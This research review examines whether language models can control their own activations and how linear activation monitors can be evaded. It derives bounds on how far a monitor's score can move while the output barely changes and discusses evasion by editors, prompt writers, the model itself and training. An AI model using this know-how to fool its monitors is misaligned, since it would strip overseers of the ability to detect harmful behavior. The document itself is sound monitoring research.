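*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tested the imitation explanation directly. A writer model produced sentences to try to raise or lower a score computed from a subject model's activations as it processed those sentences. In some runs, the same model was both writer and subject. If access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences, it should control its own score better than an equally skilled outside writer does.

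The researchers used 42 scores, most designed to be hard to guess from the text. Some were readings along random directions within bands of principal components ranked as low as 3,000th. They scaled each score so that the middle 98% of ordinary sentences covered 100 points.

After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by an average of 24 points in the requested direction, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The average shifts for three other models were within one point of zero. But the two successful models moved other subjects' scores by similar amounts, and none of the five did significantly better on itself than on others. When weaker writers supplied the sentences, the scores of Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B didn't move. Most of their success therefore came from learning which sentences moved the scores.

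A second experiment used a fixed sentence for 30 turns and told the model to either maximize or minimize the score. The scoring rule was the same under both instructions, so any general tendency for high scores to make activations more positive would cancel out in the comparison. After correction for the effects of random scores, the gap between the two instructions by the last turn was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. Seven other models stayed within 0.2 points of zero.

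So a few models have some control that doesn't depend on word choice. That control is very small, since 1.8 points is less than a tenth of a standard deviation if scores are roughly bell-shaped across sentences. Baldelli and colleagues also can't rule out that random scores behave differently under the two instructions. Size alone doesn't explain which models succeeded, because the older Qwen3-32B showed no effect. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results could differ for much larger models.

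### Naming the concept

Control looks much stronger when the prompt says what to represent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Activations on the sentence aligned more with the word's direction when models were told to think about the word than when they were told not to. Even when they were told not to, the alignment stayed somewhat above the baseline. All the models tested showed this basic pattern.

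In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) turned this task into a benchmark and ran it on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. To get a direction for "bread", they took the activation at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 99 unrelated words. They then had a model copy neutral sentences with and without an instruction about bread, and compared its activations along this direction. The benchmark used 50 sentences and ten concepts.

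The table gives four of their six measures for seven models. Three are expressed in standard deviations of the readings across sentences without an instruction. The fourth, the dial, is the rank correlation between the reading and a requested intensity from 1 to 4.

| Model | Rise when told to think about the concept | Fall below baseline when told not to | Intensity dial | Targeting a named layer | Overall score |
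| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 12.93 | 0.56 | 0.71 | −0.02 | 0.46 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 8.71 | −0.01 | 0.95 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.38 | 1.45 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 3.27 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

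The standard deviation here is small because neutral sentences barely differ in how strongly they represent bread, so a rise of 14 standard deviations could still be less than a sentence about baking would cause. Neutral sentences also leave little room for the representation to weaken, which may be why most models only return to the baseline when told not to think about the concept. The first two measures use whichever layer gives the best result, so values slightly above zero aren't evidence of control.

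The remaining two measures test when the effect occurs and how evenly it covers different kinds of word. Most models could raise a concept's activation in a requested part of the sentence, most reliably at the end. The effect was strongest on punctuation and words like "the", and in the deeper half of the network. No model could confine the effect to a named layer.

Kowalski and colleagues combine the six measures into an overall score S. They put each measure on a scale where 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control, take the geometric mean G, and set S = 2G − 1. A model with no control on suppression or layer targeting and full control on the other four measures would score 0.59, which is close to the top score of 0.54. On three of the measures, full control is defined relative to the best model tested, so S is more useful for ranking models than as an absolute quantity.

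Larger and newer models didn't score higher, and within most families the newer ones scored lower. But S increased during training in two Olmo models, from 0.09–0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training targeted this ability.

A model doesn't need access to its own internal states to produce these results. A model that follows an instruction about bread has to represent the instruction somehow, and attention can carry information about bread from the prompt to each new token. The mention of bread alone doesn't explain the results, because "do not think about bread" mentions it too. The bread direction still counts as controllable, because the reading changes with the request.

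The ability to follow such requests seems largely separate from the ability to use a score. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B did poorly on this benchmark, but Baldelli and colleagues found that they were two of the three models that could move a score with a fixed sentence. Qwen3.5-9B did well on the benchmark but showed no effect with the score.

### How many directions could a model control?

An experiment with named concepts suggests that the controllable space might have many more than 128 dimensions. Kowalski and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to think about one of 30 concepts while it factored polynomials. They measured how much its activations rose along the requested concept's direction and subtracted the average rise along the other 29. The difference was positive on average, so the shifts were at least partly specific to the requested concept. The difference shrank on harder problems,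 and on the hardest it was not clearly above zero. If thousands of nameable concepts behaved the same way, the controllable directions could span hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

Measuring how many dimensions a model can control would require giving it thousands of different instructions, recording the average shift in activations each one causes, and calculating the effective rank of those shifts after removing noise. If all the shifts were mixtures of the same 50 directions, the controllable space would have at most 50 dimensions, however many instructions the model could follow.

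## What does the usable region imply for monitors that read activations?

A linear monitor is reliable if every change that moves its score also changes the model's output or produces an unusual activation. Researchers can measure both effects, and together they limit how far the score can move while the output stays nearly the same. The limit applies to small changes in a fixed model, so it is more useful for comparing monitors than for guaranteeing that one will work.

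### A bound on the score

The monitor's score is w·h + b, so a change u to the activation h moves the score by w·u. The same change moves the output by about ½uᵀFu nats, where F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to the activation. If the output may change by at most ε, uᵀFu can be at most 2ε.

When F is invertible, we can write

w·u = (F^(−1/2)w)·(F^(1/2)u).

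A dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The first vector here has squared length wᵀF⁻¹w, and the second has squared length uᵀFu, which is at most 2ε. Therefore

|w·u| ≤ √(2ε · wᵀF⁻¹w).

A change proportional to F⁻¹w reaches this limit, so the bound can't be tightened without further restrictions on u. In *FishBack*, Wang and colleagues solved the reverse problem: they fixed the change ρ in a linear score and found the change to the activation that moves the output least. The output then moves by ρ²/(2wᵀF⁻¹w) nats, and setting this equal to ε gives the same bound. A small output change suited their aim of steering with few side effects, but it is a weakness in a monitor, because the score can change while the output stays almost the same.

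If w has a component in the null space of F, moving along that component changes the score but not the output, at least to second order, so the bound is infinite.

For example, suppose F has curvature (eigenvalue) 100 along one direction, the sensitive one, and 0.01 along another, the flat one. A monitor w of length 1 has weight 0.6 on the sensitive direction and 0.8 on the flat one. Then wᵀF⁻¹w = 0.36/100 + 0.64/0.01 ≈ 64, and for ε = 0.01 the score can move by √(0.02 × 64) ≈ 1.13. If harmful text typically scores 1 and harmless text 0, that is enough to change the monitor's classification.

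| Weight on the sensitive direction | Weight on the flat direction | Limit on movement along the flat direction | Largest change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | none | 0.014 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | none | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 1.41 |

A small weight on very flat directions can dominate the bound. If 1% of a monitor's squared weight is shifted from a sensitive direction to one that is a millionth as sensitive, the monitor's score can move about 100 times as far. Differences this large are realistic, since the eigenvalues of F in GPT-2 small span more than six orders of magnitude.

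### Checking for unusual activations

The third row of the table adds a limit on how far the activation can move from the occupied region. A common way to set one uses Σ, the covariance matrix of natural activations, to measure distance in standard deviations. The limit is uᵀΣ⁻¹u ≤ r², and the same argument as before gives

|w·u| ≤ r√(wᵀΣw).

The square root is the standard deviation of the monitor's score on natural text, so the score can move by at most r of its own standard deviations. When both limits apply, then for any t between 0 and 1,

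|w·u| ≤ √(wᵀ[tF/(2ε) + (1 − t)Σ⁻¹/r²]⁻¹w).

The smallest value over all t is the exact limit for the two constraints together. It is finite even if w has a component in the null space of F, as long as natural activations vary in every direction.

Suppose natural activations in the example have a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions, and r = 3. Movement along the flat direction is then at most 0.3, which changes the score by at most 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The sensitive direction adds less than 0.01, so the total change is at most about 0.25, which is too small to lower a score of 1 below a threshold of 0.5.

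*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies a check of this kind to a language model that screens prompts. The method computes the average activation for safe inputs and for unsafe ones, measures a new input's covariance-weighted distance from each, and flags the input if both distances exceed a threshold. The weighting matters because unusual inputs may stand out mainly in directions where normal ones barely vary. *MaRS* (2026) found this pattern in medical images, where an unweighted distance worked less well.

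In a large model, however, a single check on the whole activation can be very permissive. If natural activations are roughly Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, their squared distance from the mean averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. A threshold three standard deviations above that average is about 270 higher, so a typical activation can move about 16 standard deviations along one direction before crossing it. In the example, that would be a movement of 1.6, which is more than the output limit allows, so the check would add no further restriction. A separate check on the flat part of w would be much stricter.

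A check has to accept both harmful and harmless text, so it can't rule out a shift as large as the natural gap between them. But it can detect a mismatch between coordinates that normally change together. Suppose a sensitive coordinate x and a flat coordinate y each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.99. The output limit keeps x almost fixed. With x fixed, r = 3 allows y to move by only 3√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.42, compared with 3 if the two were uncorrelated. So a flat direction is safer to monitor if it normally varies with something the output depends on.

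A check based on covariance can also miss some abnormal activations. Finlayson and colleagues could often tell natural activations from synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance by how much later layers increased their length. The check could also use this growth at the layers where it separates the two.

### What a linear monitor leaves unread

The bound concerns changes in a monitor's score that leave the model's output the same. The score can also be wrong by staying fixed when the output changes.

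A monitor that takes r linear readings of a d-dimensional activation multiplies it by a matrix R with r rows. Any change u with Ru = 0 leaves every reading unchanged, and such changes form a space of at least d − r dimensions. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B therefore leaves 4,095 of 4,096 dimensions unread, and 100 probes leave at least 3,996. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* for a classifier that reads a linear compression of the messages passed between two models. The classifier is nonlinear, but it still can't detect such a change because its input stays the same.

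A direction that a monitor doesn't read is a problem only if behavior depends on it. For a fixed F, a monitor that takes r linear readings always leaves unread some direction with curvature of at least λᵣ₊₁, the (r + 1)th largest eigenvalue of F. If it reads the r most sensitive directions, no unread direction has curvature above λᵣ₊₁.

In the worked example, the monitor with weights 0.6 and 0.8 doesn't respond to movement along (0.8, −0.6), where the curvature is about 64. A step of 0.1 in that direction changes the output by about 0.32 nats without changing the monitor's score. If the monitor read only the sensitive direction, it would miss movement only along the flat direction, where the same step changes the output by just 0.00005 nats. Reading the directions that the behavior depends on therefore reduces both kinds of error.

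The most sensitive directions differ from text to text, so no small fixed set of probes covers them everywhere. F also measures sensitivity to any change in the next token, and most such changes have nothing to do with harm. Choosing directions purely by F could discard those that affect only later text, such as directions that represent a plan. The monitor would then lose the early warning that makes it worth having.

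### Detecting and controlling directions

A probe is trained to separate labeled examples, so the directions it uses may not affect behavior. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions that separate examples also affect behavior in Gemma-2-2B. In one case, a single direction did both. When asked for JSON, the model always wrapped it in Markdown code fences. The direction was the difference between the unembedding vectors for an opening brace and a code fence. It separated fenced from unfenced answers, and adding it at strength 3.5 removed the fences from every answer.

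The results differed for questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe distinguished invented from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onward, but adding the difference between the two groups' average activations made the model fabricate more. A second direction, built from words that open cautious answers, also detected invented entities. It was about 83° from the direction the researchers used to produce refusals, and adding it reduced fabrication only from about 70% to 40%.

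The angle isn't a good test of a monitor. The two detecting directions were also about 83° apart, although both separated the groups almost perfectly. Galeone and colleagues found that independently built directions were nearly perpendicular even for behavior they could steer. Angles also don't reflect sensitivity, whereas wᵀF⁻¹w does.

Failed steering doesn't show that a direction is flat, either. The average-difference direction changed the model's answers but didn't control the behavior in the expected way. The same caution applies to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), where steering along hallucination-probe directions corrected no errors, and to *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026), which found at most partial control from directions that detect empathy.

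Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B, using prompts that told the model to answer incorrectly. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by alignment with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

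They then removed 16 features that ranked high on both lists, which changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6% of the answers, but it moved the probe's reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features. So part of the probe's score could move a lot with relatively little effect on the answer. The probe-only features still affected answers, though, and when the researchers chose features on half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12% of answers changed for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

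### Why probes put weight in the wrong places

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace some of this weight to the way researchers fit probes. They consider probes that predict a number by least squares. Along a principal component with variance σ², the fitted weight is

weight = c/(σ² + γ/n)

where c is the component's covariance with the target in the sample, n is the number of examples, and γ is a penalty on large weights (ridge regularization). Even if a component has no real relationship with the target, c is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample. Without the penalty, its typical weight is s/(σ√n), where s is the target's standard deviation. With 8,000 examples and s = 1, that is 0.011 for σ = 1 and 11 for σ = 0.001. A modest penalty greatly reduces the second weight and barely affects the first.

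To test this, they fitted probes for people's birth years to activations from 8,000 prompts in Llama-2-7B. They then patched activations from one person to another along the probe's direction and checked whether the model's predicted decade of birth changed to match the first person's. Patching along the unpenalized probe's direction gave a squared error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalized probe's direction gave 7.1, and a direction learned by DAS gave 6.4.

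This test moves activations only by natural amounts, so a low-variance direction receives a tiny change and may seem inert even if F is large along it. An editor who makes larger changes isn't limited in this way. A penalty on wᵀF⁻¹w would target the bound directly but would require estimating F.

Reading only directions that affect behavior can also make a monitor less accurate. On a target with variance 1, the unpenalized probe had a prediction error of 0.07, the penalized one 0.25 and the DAS direction 0.69. The 0.07 is too low, because the probe had 4,096 weights and the researchers tested it on the same 8,000 prompts they used to fit it. The standard correction suggests an error of about 0.28 on new prompts. But the penalized probe's error is also much lower than the DAS direction's, which suggests that much of the readable information about birth year lies outside the one direction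 that best controls the answer.

### Where the bound fails

The formula ½uᵀFu can be far from the true KL divergence when the change u is large. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) gives exact bounds on the error at the final activation, where token scores are a linear function of the activation. The bounds depend on the largest change to any token's score minus the smallest.

| Range of score changes | True KL divergence divided by ½uᵀFu | Factor that makes the monitor bound safe |
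| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.74 to 1.44 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 0.57 to 2.19 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.32 to 11.4 | 1.77 |
| 10 | 0.18 to 440 | 2.36 |

The last column shows that even a fairly large change at the final layer loosens the bound by a factor of only about two, which is reassuring. The table doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the layers after them can add nonlinearity between the activation and the output. A direction in which a small step barely changes the output may also become sensitive where the activation leaves a plateau.

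Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that a change u of any size to the final activation produces a KL divergence of at most ½‖Wu‖², where W is the unembedding matrix. Every change with ‖Wu‖² ≤ 2ε therefore stays within a KL tolerance of ε. If WᵀW is invertible, at least one of these changes moves the score of a linear monitor with weights w by √(2ε·wᵀ(WᵀW)⁻¹w), so the monitor is at least that vulnerable.

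The KL divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token therefore allows 5 nats over 500 tokens, enough to make the answer quite different. If the limit is 0.01 nats for the whole answer, and the monitor averages its scores over T tokens with the same F, the average can move by at most √(2ε·wᵀF⁻¹w/T), which is 0.11 for 100 tokens in the example. Using the highest token score does not reduce the possible change in this way if one token determines that score, because all of the divergence could occur at that token.

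These sums treat positions as independent, but Entesari and colleagues point out that a change at one token alters the text used to generate later tokens. Attention also passes a changed activation directly to later positions. Including these later effects in F would usually tighten the bound for a change at one position.

Changing an activation at a layer after the monitored one can change the output without changing the monitor's reading at that position. Reading several layers helps, but a change at one layer also affects the readings at later layers, so the bounds for each layer can't simply be added.

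For a nonlinear monitor, the gradient of its score can replace w for small changes. The gradient varies from point to point, so the bound may fail as soon as the activation crosses a bend in the decision boundary. A nonlinear monitor can also perform checks that no linear one can, such as the circle check in the toy model.

Finally, requiring a small ε is much stricter than requiring the same behavior. A model could explain the same dangerous procedure in different words, with a KL divergence of many nats. The bound covers only changes that barely alter the next-token probabilities, so it can greatly understate how far a monitor's score can move while the answer remains harmful.

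### Who moves the activation

The bound applies best to an outside editor, who can add any u, including one that takes the activation off-distribution. Someone with that much access could often switch the monitor off instead, so accidents may matter more in practice. For example, an operator who adds αv to make answers friendlier also shifts every score at that layer by α(w·v). The operator can subtract this shift at the steered layer, but has to measure the effect on monitors at later layers.

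A prompt writer can use only activations that text produces. Mishra and colleagues found no prompt that reproduced the steered activations they tested, so a prompt writer may be unable to produce the change F⁻¹w. But a prompt writer doesn't have to keep the output within ε of anything, and rewording a request moves the activation in many directions at once. To measure whether rewording can evade a monitor, one would compare the monitor's scores on many differently worded requests that lead to the same harmful behavior. An off-distribution check might catch strings of random tokens, but it would probably accept fluent rewordings.

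A model responding to instructions in its context can shift its activations only along its controllable directions. Ji-An and colleagues found that control was easier along meaningful directions and those with high variance. Monitors usually target meaningful concepts, and regularization favors high-variance directions, so the properties that make a probe stable may also make its score easier for the model to change. But the effects of this control are tiny when the model must repeat a fixed sentence, and Baldelli and colleagues found no model that learned to lower a safety monitor's score from feedback.

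Unlike the other three cases, training changes the model's weights, which changes F, Σ and the relation between w and the behavior. A bound calculated before training doesn't apply afterward. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that training against a fixed probe can lower the probe's score while the unwanted behavior remains, although a newly fitted probe can still detect the concept.

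Ordinary model updates can also break a monitor. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four monitoring tasks on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then retested them after twelve kinds of update. The table shows how often a probe's AUROC fell by at least 0.05.

| Update | Share of tests with a large drop |
| --- | --- |
| Quantization (storing numbers with fewer bits) | 2% |
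| LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices) | 43% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 54% |

Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss. Duan also tried realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, and this worked in all 111 tested cases that needed repair. So the information was usually still present, but the old w no longer read it well.

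*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in Qwen2.5-3B, where standard probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a 100-point scale) after the model was fine-tuned on refusals. But a probe can still work after a large change in activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful prompts carried over to models trained on another model's outputs, even though those models' activations had rotated. A probe's performance depends on whether the difference between harmful and harmless activations still has a large component along w, so a monitor needs retesting on labeled examples after each round of fine-tuning.
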